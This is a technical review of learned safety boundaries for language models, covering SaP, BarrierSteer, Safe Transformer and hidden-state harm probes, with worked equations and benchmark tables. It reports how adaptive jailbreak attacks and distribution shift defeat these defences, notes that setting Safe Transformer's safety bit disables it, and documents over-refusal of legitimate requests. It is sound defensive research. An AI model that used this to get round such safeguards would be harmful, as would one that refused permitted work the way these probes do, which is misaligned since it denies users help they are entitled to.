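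The training data are hidden states from a model's answers to jailbreak prompts. Every token inherits the label of its answer, safe or unsafe. Let $v_k = \langle \phi_k, f\rangle - \xi_k$ be the amount by which a state violates constraint $k$. The main part of the training loss is

$$\sum_{\text{safe}} \sum_{k} \max(0,\ m + v_k) \;+\; \sum_{\text{unsafe}} \max(0,\ m - v_z)$$

where $m$ is a margin. A safe state adds nothing to the loss if it satisfies every constraint by at least $m$. An unsafe state only has to violate one constraint $z$ by at least $m$. With $m = 5$ and a single constraint, a safe state with $v = -3$ costs 2 and an unsafe one with $v = 4$ costs 1. The program starts by assigning each unsafe state to the constraint it violates most, then reassigns some at random so that a few constraints don't do all the work. Even so, many constraints rarely came into play.

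Chen and colleagues compute the vector $f$ with what they call a concept encoder, which multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix to get 16,384 numbers and sets the negative ones to zero. Extra loss terms favour vectors that are mostly zeros, an idea borrowed from sparse autoencoders. Some constraints specialised, although the training labels did not distinguish between kinds of harm. One reacted strongly to words about kidnapping and another to sexual content.

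The encoder also reduced the average success rate of seven attacks on Ministral-8B from 51.5% to 1.7%. It sets negative numbers to zero, which bends the boundary of SaP's safe set in the space of hidden states, although the set's sides are flat in the space of $f$. Tran and colleagues' description of SaP as limited to linear boundaries is therefore true only of the encoded vectors.

### Moving a state back inside

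Leave the encoder aside for a moment, and let the only constraint be $3h_1 + 4h_2 \le 10$. The hidden state $(4, 2)$ scores 20, which is 10 too many. For a direction $\phi$ of any length and an upper limit $\xi$, the earlier projection formula becomes

$$h' = h - \frac{\max(0,\ \langle\phi,h\rangle - \xi)}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi$$

Since $\lVert\phi\rVert^2 = 25$, the formula subtracts 0.4 times $(3, 4)$ and gives $(2.8, 0.4)$. This point scores exactly 10.

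With several half-spaces, applying the formula to each in turn may not work. Let a second constraint require $h_2 \ge 1$. The point $(2.8, 0.4)$ violates it, and raising $h_2$ to 1 gives $(2.8, 1)$, which scores 12.4 and breaks the first constraint again. The nearest point that satisfies both is $(2, 1)$. With 30 constraints and an encoder, SaP has no formula for this point, so it searches for one at every token:

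$$\min_{h'} \lVert h' - h\rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_k(h') \le 0 \text{ for every } k$$

This distance adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates, so it favours changing only a few of them. For the first constraint alone, the answer would be $(4, -0.5)$, which changes one coordinate by 2.5, while the formula above changes two coordinates by a total of 2.8.

In practice, SaP approximates the solution with 100 small steps that reduce the sum of the distance and a weighted penalty for violations, so the constraints become soft. In the example, lowering $h_2$ by one unit adds 1 to the distance and removes 4 units of violation, so the search moves the state only if the penalty's weight is above 1/4. Another term rewards moving deeper into half-spaces that already contain the state. For Qwen2-1.5B, this term's weight was 500 times that of the violation penalty, so the search did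 little to find the nearest safe state.

### SaP under attack

Chen and colleagues tested SaP with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attack methods. Eight of their nine attacks came from HarmBench, and the ninth was an adaptive attack, which searches for a prompt that works on a particular model. The table gives the average attack success rate and the accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

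| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SaP | MMLU, no defence | MMLU, SaP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% | 45.8% | 45.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% | 52.7% | 52.7% |

The average for Qwen2-1.5B comes mostly from the adaptive attack, which succeeded every time, with or without SaP. The other eight attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on average.

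Chen and colleagues observed that SaP can make the output incoherent under many attacks, especially with Ministral-8B. Incoherent text is rarely harmful, so it counts as a defeated attack. The 3.25% for Ministral-8B therefore does not mean that the model refused or gave a sensible alternative in the other 96.75% of cases. The damage seems confined to attacks. In ordinary conversations, a language model judge rated the steered Ministral-8B at 8.33, compared with 7.26 for the original.

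One variant of SaP outputs "Sorry" as soon as it detects an unsafe state, instead of steering the state. It blocked every adaptive attack on Ministral-8B, but the model's MMLU accuracy fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, so the polytope must have flagged a large share of the harmless exam questions as unsafe. With steering, the same false alarms do little harm, probably because a small change to the hidden state seldom changes the model's answer.

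An accurate classifier doesn't guarantee good steering either. Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network to tell safe states from unsafe ones and steered with it instead of the polytope. On Ministral-8B, it classified states slightly more accurately than the polytope did (92.9% against 90.8%), but attacks on the steered model still succeeded about 41% of the time on average.

### Barrier functions

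Tran and colleagues nevertheless use neural networks to define the boundary. Their method, BarrierSteer, trains these networks with a different loss and replaces SaP's search with a formula from control engineering, which studies how to make machines such as robots behave as intended.

An engineer who wants to keep a robot away from a wall can define a barrier function $b$ that is positive at a safe distance, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The controller then allows only movements that satisfy

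$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, b$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number. Far from the wall, $b$ is large and may fall quickly. As $b$ approaches zero it has to fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. A robot that starts inside the safe set therefore stays there, with $b(t) \ge b(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$. Outside the safe set $b$ is negative, so the condition forces it to rise, and the violation shrinks by at least a factor of $e^{-\alpha}$ per unit of time. If some movement always satisfies the condition, $b$ is a control barrier function.

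Engineers usually know where the safe region ends, but BarrierSteer has to learn its barriers from labelled hidden states. Its loss, which resembles SaP's, trains every barrier to be non-negative on safe states and at least one to be clearly negative on unsafe states. The standard version uses four five-layer networks. For Qwen2-1.5B, they have 23.6 million parameters in total, slightly fewer than SaP's 25.7 million.

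Hidden states also jump from one token to the next, whereas a robot moves continuously. BarrierSteer treats the jump from the previous token's state $h_{t-1}$ to the proposed state $h_t$ as a velocity. If every barrier is non-negative at $h_t$, the program changes nothing. Otherwise, it looks for the movement $u$ closest to the model's own that satisfies the barrier conditions:

$$\min_u \lVert u - (h_t - h_{t-1})\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle\nabla b_k(h_t), u\rangle + \alpha\, b_k(h_t) \ge 0$$

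Here $\nabla b_k$ is the gradient of $b_k$. This is a quadratic program, because it minimises a squared distance subject to linear inequalities. Each inequality defines a half-space of permitted movements, so with one barrier the solution is again a projection onto a half-space. The corrected state is $h_{t-1} + u$.

### One correction in numbers

Let the barrier be $b(h) = 2 - h_1$, so the safe states are those with $h_1 \le 2$, and let $\alpha = 0.01$. The model proposes the state $(3, 1)$, where $b = -1$. The gradient is $(-1, 0)$, so the condition becomes $-u_1 - 0.01 \ge 0$. The first coordinate must therefore fall by at least 0.01, whatever its previous value. The second coordinate can move as the model proposed.

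| Previous state | Model's movement | Permitted movement | Corrected state | $b$ after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (−0.01, 1) | (0.99, 1) | 1.01, inside |
| (2.5, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (−0.01, 1) | (2.49, 1) | −0.49, outside |

In the first row, the correction goes further than it needs to, because the nearest safe state to $(3, 1)$ is $(2, 1)$. In the second row, the corrected state is still outside the safe region. If the model kept proposing states with $h_1 = 3$, and each corrected state became the starting point for the next token, reaching the boundary would take 50 tokens. By then the model could have written a harmful paragraph. Tran and colleagues state that one correction may not bring the state into the safe set.

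A larger $\alpha$ brings the state back sooner. With $\alpha = 1$, the first coordinate must fall by at least 1, so the corrected states are $(0, 1)$ and $(1.5, 1)$, both inside the safe region. But $(0, 1)$ is far from the model's uncorrected state.

### Merging several barriers

Solving the quadratic program for many barriers takes time, so BarrierSteer normally merges them into one:

$$B(h) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\kappa\, b_k(h)}$$

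$B$ is never greater than the smallest $b_k$, so if $B$ is non-negative, every barrier is too. A larger $\kappa$ brings $B$ closer to that smallest value. For two barriers with values 0.5 and 1, $B$ is almost exactly 0.5 when $\kappa = 100$, but only 0.03 when $\kappa = 1$.

With merging, each corrected token took 2.4 milliseconds on Qwen2-1.5B, compared with 34 for solving the quadratic program directly and 191 for SaP's search. Generating a set of answers took 35 seconds without a defence, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

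It also lets an operator add a barrier for a new kind of harm without retraining the others. Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers for Qwen2-1.5B, one for each category of harm in the WildGuardMix dataset. The unprotected model gave harmful answers to 22.8% of the test prompts. With one barrier, the rate averaged 4.7% across all categories, including those the barrier had not been trained on. Merging all 14 lowered the rate to 0.9% when the barriers were neural networks and to 2.9% when they were flat boundaries.

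The 0.9% came from an extreme setting, however. With 14 barriers and $\kappa = 0.01$, the formula implies that $B$ can be non-negative only if the barriers' values average at least 264, so any correction based on $B$ is likely to be very strong, and the experiment also used $\alpha = 1$. The harmful rate alone does not measure whether the model still answered harmless questions. In another experiment, which varied $\kappa$ with four barriers on Gemma-2-9B, MMLU accuracy was 71.0% at $\kappa = 100$ and 44.3% at $\kappa = 1$.

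### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

Tran and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that the corrected movement satisfies the barrier condition for $B$. So $B$ stays non-negative if the state was inside the merged safe set, and if the state was outside, the violation shrinks to at most $e^{-\alpha}$ times its previous size. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the guaranteed reduction is about 1% per token, so halving the violation can take 69 tokens.

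The formula for $u$ solves the quadratic program exactly, so the inequality $\langle\nabla B, u\rangle + \alpha B \ge 0$ holds. If the hidden state moves with velocity $u$, the left-hand side equals $dB/dt + \alpha B$, and a standard result about differential inequalities gives the exponential bounds.

One assumption is that the barriers have continuous gradients. This holds by design, because the networks use only smooth functions and the merging formula preserves smoothness.

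The theorem also assumes that the program can choose the movement freely. This is true at the layer where the program intervenes, since it can overwrite the vector with any other. But it doesn't control what the model produces for the next token, which may be just as unsafe.

The assumption about small steps is much harder to defend. It requires the hidden state to change gradually and the difference between two consecutive states to describe its local motion well, but consecutive states belong to different tokens and can be far apart. The proof also assumes that the program measures the barrier and its gradient at the state where the movement starts, but the program measures them at the proposed state instead of the previous one.

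With a curved boundary, this mismatch can push a state out of the safe set. For example, a state with one coordinate could have the barrier $b(h) = 1 - h^2$, which is non-negative from −1 to 1. If $\alpha = 1$, the previous state is 0.9 and the proposed state is −3, then the barrier at the proposed state is −8 and its slope is 6, so the condition is $6u - 8 \ge 0$. The program therefore adds 1.33 to the previous state and gets 2.23, which is outside the safe set on the other side. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the step is far too large for the assumption to hold, but it shows why checking $B$ again after each correction would be worthwhile.

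*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) addresses the same problem more explicitly for general control systems. It proves that a barrier in a learned latent space keeps the original system safe if the latent model's error in predicting motion is small enough. BarrierSteer's Theorem 1 has no such error term, so it can't be used to calculate how much inaccuracy the method can tolerate.

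Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns hidden states, not text, and depends on the learned barriers being correct. They rule out a worst-case guarantee for text because no finite set of examples covers every possible answer, and because later layers can still produce unsafe text from a state that the barriers accept.

### Leaving a margin

A barrier condition allows a state to come arbitrarily close to the boundary, so even a small error might carry it across. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, design a filter that also keeps the state a minimum distance from the boundary, as measured by a toxicity classifier's score. The filter uses a function that grows without limit as the state approaches this minimum. Here too, the correction is a projection onto a half-space.

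Singh and colleagues prove that the distance never falls below its starting value or a chosen target, whichever is smaller. Their proof is for an idealised transformer, in which vectors change continuously from layer to layer, and they make no claims about deployed models. It assumes that the classifier is smooth and that corrections can be any size. The result holds only where the filter can influence the classifier's score, and only if the initial state isn't heading towards the boundary too fast.

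Singh and colleagues tested the filter in a simulation with two tokens, each represented by a point on a circle. The median trial came no closer than 0.34 to the toxicity threshold, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier filter. None of the 150 trials crossed the threshold, but 1.3% came closer than the 0.1 margin that the theorem guarantees. They suspect that the difference between continuous and step-by-step correction is the cause. If so, overly large steps caused margin violations even in a simple system whose safe set the researchers knew exactly.

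A margin can also compensate for some error in the classifier. If a smooth substitute's score never differs from the original classifier's by more than 0.04, a margin of 0.1 on the substitute guarantees a margin of at least 0.06 on the original. Nobody can similarly bound the difference between a classifier's score and actual harm.

### BarrierSteer's results on new requests

For their main experiment, Tran and colleagues divided HarmBench's 400 harmful requests into 320 for training and 80 for testing. They trained SaP and BarrierSteer on the same data and attacked four models with nine methods, all of which had also supplied training examples. They also ran an adaptive attack, not used in training either defence, that searched for prompts that worked while the defence was running. The next table also shows how many harmless XSTest prompts each model refused and its accuracy on MMLU and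 on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

| Model | Defence | Nine attacks | Adaptive attack | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 19.50% | 70.0% | 28.0% | 71.9% | 74.2% |
| | SaP | 8.00% | 67.3% | 33.3% | 71.9% | 73.7% |
| | BarrierSteer | 0.00% | 53.0% | 32.0% | 71.9% | 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | None | 51.19% | 74.0% | 20.4% | 64.7% | 64.2% |
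| | SaP | 23.91% | 70.0% | 15.6% | 64.5% | 64.7% |
| | BarrierSteer | 0.83% | 19.6% | 21.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | None | 6.06% | 72.0% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 20.9% |
| | SaP | 6.88% | 76.0% | 38.7% | 46.6% | 20.9% |
| | BarrierSteer | 1.28% | 1.6% | 43.4% | 46.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | None | 23.89% | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.94% |
| | SaP | 5.35% | 63.3% | 29.5% | 55.7% | 12.63% |
| | BarrierSteer | 0.66% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 12.95% |

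BarrierSteer did better than SaP against the nine attacks on every model and scored similarly on the other tests. Its advantage comes from both the boundary and the correction. In a test on Gemma-2-9B that used the learned barriers only to decide when to act, 18.2% of the attacks succeeded when a fixed direction was then added, and 12.5% when one was removed.

Tran and colleagues say they used $\alpha = 0.01$ for the table, but in their detailed results the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama appear under $\alpha = 0.1$, and only Qwen's match 0.01. The difference matters most for Ministral-8B. An operator who copied the stated setting would get a much weaker defence than the table suggests. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the nine attacks succeeded 8.57% of the time, the adaptive attack succeeded 61.33% of the time, and GSM8K accuracy was 53.0%.

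Results also vary between training runs. For AutoDAN, one of the nine attacks, the mean success rate on Ministral-8B was 6.5% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14.53. These figures are consistent with four runs at 0% and one at 32.5%. An operator would therefore have to test the particular barriers they trained.

Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K's arithmetic problems fell by almost half with BarrierSteer, which contradicts the claim that the method preserves a model's usefulness. The boundary may not be the cause, since SaP, adding a direction and directional ablation all left Qwen with between 12.4% and 13.1%, and reducing $\alpha$ to 0.001 didn't help. These results suggest that the cause is something the steering programs had in common, perhaps how they intervened in the model.

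### Two scores for the same method

Attacks on Ministral-8B with SaP succeeded 3.25% of the time in the original study and 23.91% in the rerun. The original average includes the adaptive attack, which the rerun reports separately. Excluding that attack, SaP reduced the success rate in the original study from about 50% to 1.7%, which makes the gap between the two studies wider.

The way each team divided its data probably explains part of the difference between the results. Chen and colleagues trained on 80% of the prompts from the three most effective attacks and tested on the rest, so a training prompt and a test prompt could make the same harmful request in different words. A boundary that had only learned to recognise those requests would pass this test but do badly on the 80 new requests in the rerun. An operator cannot list every harmful request in advance, so in this respect the rerun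 is more informative about real use.

The rerun is less demanding in another respect, because it used the same nine kinds of attack for training and testing, whereas SaP was originally trained on three and tested on nine. BarrierSteer's 0.83% therefore applies to new requests that use kinds of attack seen in training.

The data split may not fully explain the difference. Neither team trained on the adaptive attack, yet it succeeded against SaP 14% of the time in the original study and 70% in the rerun. The search settings also differed. For Ministral-8B, the original study gave the penalty for violations a weight of 0.25, while the rerun normally used 2 and scaled the distance differently. When Tran and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 20 on Gemma-2-9B, the attack success rate against SaP stayed between 8.0% and 8.5%, but the weight may matter more for Ministral. Running BarrierSteer on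 the original split would help separate the effect of the data split from that of the search settings.

### Attackers who adapt, and stronger steering

The nine attacks almost never succeeded against BarrierSteer on any of the four models. The adaptive attack's success rate ranged from 1.6% on Llama2-7B to 53% on Gemma-2-9B, where it varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points. Stronger steering did not help Gemma. The adaptive attack succeeded at least 53% of the time at each of the seven strengths tested, although the nine other attacks never succeeded at six of them.

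Some simpler defences withstood the adaptive attack about as well or better, but they made the models much less useful. Adding a reminder to be responsible to Llama2-7B's prompt cut the attack's success to 2%, but the model then refused 68% of harmless prompts and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 20.9% to 9.6%. Directional ablation reduced the attack's success on Gemma-2-9B to 32%, but GSM8K accuracy dropped from 74.2% to 49.5%.

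On Qwen2-1.5B, increasing $\alpha$ did reduce adaptive attacks, with growing side effects:

| $\alpha$ | Nine attacks | Adaptive attack | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.20% | 56.8% | 28.00% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.66% | 24.8% | 29.44% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.06% | 12.7% | 60.13% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| 1 | 0.00% | 2.7% | 76.93% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

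Even the smallest $\alpha$ stopped nearly all of the nine familiar attacks. The worked example suggests that this is because most of the correction from the state $(1, 0)$ cancels the model's own movement of 2 towards the unsafe side, and $\alpha$ adds only the last hundredth. At the other extreme, a model that refuses three out of four harmless prompts is of little use to most people. An operator has to choose $\alpha$ for each model and test harmless requests as carefully as attacks.

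### A safety bit trained into the model

SaP and BarrierSteer don't change the model's weights. In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) instead train a safety switch into the model. They insert a small module halfway through the layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. From the prompt's hidden states, the module computes a safety bit (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe) and some additional bits that mostly affect the wording of the answer. The later layers receive all these bits as extra input.

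In the first stage of training, the module learns to classify 36,000 prompts, half of them safe, while the original model stays fixed. The second stage pairs each of 9,000 ordinary prompts with a helpful answer when the bit is 1 and a refusal when it is 0. Because the prompts are the same in both cases, the later layers must learn to use the bit to decide whether to help.

The later layers followed the bit very well when a person set it, but the module often set it wrongly. With the bit at 0, the model refused every XSTest prompt. With the bit at 1, it answered 95.2% of the harmless prompts and refused 39% of the harmful ones, much like the original model (94.8% and 42%). When the module set the bit itself, the model refused 99.5% of the harmful prompts but answered only about 32% of the harmless ones. For example, it refused to explain how to kill a Python process.

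On three collections of harmful questions, the average attack success rate fell from 24.1% to about 2.2%. The main exception was a set of elaborately worded requests with text added at the end, where 18.6% to 20.4% of attacks succeeded, depending on how the module calculated the bit. Only 5.8% succeeded against the same base model after ordinary fine-tuning on the helpful answers alone. GSM8K accuracy dropped from 36.1% to 24.0%, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the lack of mathematics in the training data and to information lost in the module.

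Building the switch into the model also makes it harder to replace. An operator can turn off BarrierSteer or train new barriers in minutes once the hidden states are available, but Safe Transformer's later layers were trained to use the module's output. Anyone with access to the model's internals can also set the bit to 1, which makes the model answer harmful requests about as often as the original model did.

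## How learned safety boundaries behave on new kinds of input

SaP stopped far fewer attacks when Tran and colleagues tested it on harmful requests absent from its training data. SaP and BarrierSteer both use a classifier of hidden states to define the edge of the safe set, and most of the evidence on how such classifiers handle unfamiliar input comes from probes. A probe scores a hidden state without changing it, so experiments on probes can test a boundary separately from the correction a safety layer would make.

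### Ranking and thresholds

A probe flags every request that scores above a threshold. Studies usually report its AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a probe with a high AUROC can still misclassify many requests if its threshold is badly set.

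Suppose the harmless requests in the training data score 1, 2 and 3, the harmful ones score 7, 8 and 9, and the operator sets the threshold at 6. On a new subject, the harmless requests score 7, 8 and 9 and the harmful ones score 13, 14 and 15. AUROC is 1 in both cases, but the old threshold blocks every request on the new subject, while a threshold of 10 would block only the harmful ones there.

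A new threshold doesn't help as much when the scores of harmless and harmful requests overlap. Suppose a harmless and a harmful request about medicines score 1 and 2, a pair about locks scores 3 and 4, and a pair about malware scores 5 and 6. The harmful request scores higher in every pair, but the subject affects the score more than the harm does. The AUROC is 0.67, and any threshold gets at least two of the six requests wrong.

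### Leaving out a whole dataset

Researchers often test a probe by pooling prompts from many datasets and setting aside a random share, so the test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared this with a stricter test, in which each dataset in turn was left out of training and used for testing. The 18 datasets contained 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, instructions hidden in documents, and ordinary questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 in the stricter one. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

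One possible reason is that the probe learns to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, such as emails from the company Enron. A probe that recognises Enron emails can label them all correctly without detecting any features of an attack. The hidden state does contain information about the source, since another classifier could use its features to identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time.

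This shortcut may not explain the whole drop, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 percentage points on datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports that the shortcut features Fomin identified did not cause the gap. Standard remedies such as reweighting the training examples did not close it, and neither did projecting out the directions that identify a dataset. Those directions partly overlap with the ones that carry information about safety, so deleting them probably removes some of what the probe needs.

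The best place to read the hidden state also depended on the attack. On HarmBench's harmful requests, the Llama probe's accuracy was 43% when it read the last token of the user's message and 65% when it read the last token before the answer. On a set of attacks hidden in emails, the same change lowered accuracy from 71% to 29%. The designer of a safety layer has to choose in advance which model layer and token positions to read, and these results suggest that no choice is best for every attack.

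### Harmful and legitimate requests on one topic

Leaving out a dataset changes the prompts' subject, style and source at once. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tried to keep the subject and phrasing similar and change only what the person wants done. For example, one person might want to adapt a malicious program to attack someone, while another wants to analyse such a program for a company that has been attacked. Language models drafted these pairs of requests, and Schwarz reviewed every pair by hand. The final set has 450 pairs in four groups, with 70 pairs in the main group.

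Schwarz built a probe for each of five models by taking a difference of means, the same calculation researchers use to find a refusal direction. The harmful examples were 100 requests from AdvBench, a set of bluntly harmful instructions, and the harmless ones were 100 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Schwarz used another 100 from each set to choose the layer and the threshold. The threshold was set so that about 95% of the harmful requests scored above it. The probe and threshold stayed fixed for all the main tests.

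In the table, the broad test compares 320 other AdvBench requests with XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. The last column shows the error after Schwarz chose a new threshold using some of the pairs and tested it on the rest. This error is the average of the share of harmful requests missed and the share of harmless ones blocked, so guessing would give 50%.

| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, pairs | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | XSTest prompts blocked | Error with new threshold |
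|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 0 of 250 | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 3 of 250 | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 | 0 of 250 | 22.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 | 1 of 250 | 28.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 | 0 of 250 | 22.9% |

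The probe on Llama caught every harmful request but also blocked 69 of the 70 harmless ones, so it did barely better than blocking everything. It still scored the harmful request above the harmless one in 58 of the 70 pairs, and it blocked none of the XSTest prompts. The harmless requests in Schwarz's pairs scored much higher than XSTest's harmless prompts. They are about dangerous subjects, whereas most of XSTest's harmless prompts only sound dangerous.

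Both problems from the numerical examples appear here. The original threshold was far too low for these subjects, and a new one reduced Llama's average error from 49.3% to 32.9%. The remaining error comes from overlapping scores, because a legitimate request on one subject can score higher than a harmful request on another. Results on the other three groups were similar, and the original thresholds blocked between 46.5% and 100% of the harmless requests.

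Schwarz calls this combination of good broad ranking and persistent errors on matched pairs an "entanglement wall", and set statistical criteria for it in advance. The Llama model and both Mistral models met all the criteria, while the evidence for the two Qwen models was mixed. Other developers had altered the Llama model and the smaller Qwen to stop them refusing requests, but this doesn't seem to explain the results, since only one of the two met all the criteria.

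For each model, Schwarz also trained logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network on the same AdvBench and Alpaca requests. These classifiers blocked at most 21.4% of the harmless requests, but caught only 20.0% to 67.1% of the harmful ones. Schwarz set all the thresholds by the same 95% rule, so an operator who looked only at the original data would have had no warning that one kind of probe would block too much and the others too little.

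A classifier can do well on the broad test using wording alone. Two classifiers that used only the words or short strings of letters in a request had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on that test, but 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs, little better than guessing. The loss of accuracy is therefore not specific to hidden states, and the probes kept more of their ranking ability than the text classifiers did.

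The pairs are artificial and deliberately difficult, so the blocking rates do not predict how often a probe would block ordinary users' requests. No second person checked the labels, though a language model agreed with 94.2% of them. Leaving out the pairs where it disagreed changed AUROC by at most 0.023. The same model rated the two requests as similar in form in only 72.1% of its comparisons, so the phrasing may have revealed the correct label in some pairs.

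### What a projection layer inherits

SaP, BarrierSteer and AlphaSteer also learn from labelled hidden states, so their boundaries could fail in the same ways. They would correct legitimate answers on a subject that shifts every score towards the unsafe side, and would not correct for new kinds of harmful requests that score on the safe side. A guarantee about the hidden state does not rule out either error.

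On a false alarm, however, a probe used as a gate blocks the request, whereas a projection layer changes the hidden state by an amount that depends on how far the state lies outside the boundary. A small change may leave the answer intact, as SaP's exam scores suggest, so Llama's 69 blocked requests do not imply that a projection layer would spoil 69 answers. Schwarz did not test any steering methods.

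Schwarz's and Fomin's probes read the user's request, while SaP and BarrierSteer read the answer as the model writes it. The answer may reveal more about whether the model is helping with something harmful, but a harmful answer may also share most of its vocabulary with a legitimate one. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, argues that monitors should read the start of the answer because an attacker can craft a prompt whose hidden state looks harmless. Mitra has since reported coding errors that leave the paper's experimental results unsupported.

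Schwarz's results also cast doubt on how researchers measure over-refusal. All five of Schwarz's probes did almost perfectly on XSTest, the benchmark used to test AlphaSteer and BarrierSteer, but they blocked most of the matched harmless requests. A good XSTest score therefore doesn't show that a nurse can ask about overdoses or that a security analyst can ask about malware. Testing a projection layer on matched pairs would be a natural next step, although researchers would have to write their own pairs because Schwarz withheld the requests as sensitive.

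### Training on closer examples

For three of the models, Schwarz also trained new classifiers on some of the 70 matched pairs and tested them on the rest. AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995, and the average error fell to between 3.6% and 11.4%. Classifiers trained on these pairs also worked on two of the other groups, with AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982. The hidden states therefore contain information that separates the two kinds of request, even though the original probes didn't use it well.

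Some of that information may come from wording. When Schwarz trained the text-only classifiers on matched pairs too, their AUROCs were about 0.95. Language models wrote all the pairs, and they may phrase harmful and legitimate requests differently in ways that real users do not. A test on pairs that people wrote independently would be more convincing.

Probes trained on a broader set of requests did better, even though the set contained no matched pairs. Schwarz fitted them to about 4,000 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, using methods that account for the spread of the hidden states, as SASA and LEACE do. One of these methods ranked all 70 pairs correctly in each of the three models, with AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974. Several other details also changed, including how the probes combined information from different tokens, so the improvement can't be credited to the data alone.

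The thresholds remained a problem. Schwarz set them on the broader collection, where they blocked one of 479 harmless requests. On the 70 pairs, the same thresholds blocked 9 to 18 of the 70 harmless requests (13% to 26%), depending on the model and method, and caught 87.1% to 97.1% of the harmful ones. On the other three groups, they blocked a smaller share of harmless requests (5% to 14%) but caught as few as 56.2% of the harmful ones.

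An operator with a narrow application may do better to train a separate boundary for it. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, needed only 500 labelled examples to train a probe for each field. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a probe misses unsafe prompts or flags safe ones. The probes scored above 0.90 in finance, regulation and law, but only in the mid-0.70s on some social media prompts. Each probe was tested in the field it was trained on, so these scores don't show that one boundary works across fields.

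David and Fomin improved transfer by adding a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe used the hidden state at the end of this instruction, and the software then discarded the instruction so that it didn't affect the model's answer to the user. On nine held-out datasets with malicious prompts, AUROC rose by an average of 0.038 for Llama, 0.032 for Gemma and 0.006 for Qwen.

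Asking the model to classify the input as "A" or "B" worked about as well as giving it meaningful categories, whereas an irrelevant fact about the ocean made almost no difference for Llama. David and Fomin conclude that the request to classify matters more than the named categories. In Gemma, the instruction seems to bring the directions that mark different kinds of attack closer together. With the instruction, a direction learned from other datasets separated a new dataset's prompts with an AUROC of 0.93, up from 0.74 without it.

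The improvement is in ranking, so an operator still has to find a suitable threshold. A projection layer could use such a reading to decide whether to steer an answer, but it couldn't apply the same boundary to the answer's hidden states, because they don't come after the added instruction.

More training data cannot supply facts that are missing from the text. A security consultant with permission to test a company's network and a criminal without it may send exactly the same request, and a probe that reads only that request must give both the same score. Someone can claim in the prompt to have permission, but the probe cannot check the claim. Schwarz suggests that systems use verified information about a person's role and permissions, much as the AWS gateway described earlier takes account of who is logged in.

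### Google's probes for Gemini

Developers of commercial models face many of these changes in input at once. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on other kinds of input. These included prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, in which the contents of code repositories surrounded the requests.

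The simplest probe, which averages the scores of all the tokens, failed on long prompts. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and every token of ordinary code scores −1. The request alone averages 5, but adding 900,000 tokens of code brings the average to almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the request.

A probe can use the highest token score instead, which a long text can't dilute. But a long text also has more harmless tokens that might score high by chance. One such probe caught every long attack but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. As a compromise, the researchers preferred a probe that calculates a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of those averages.

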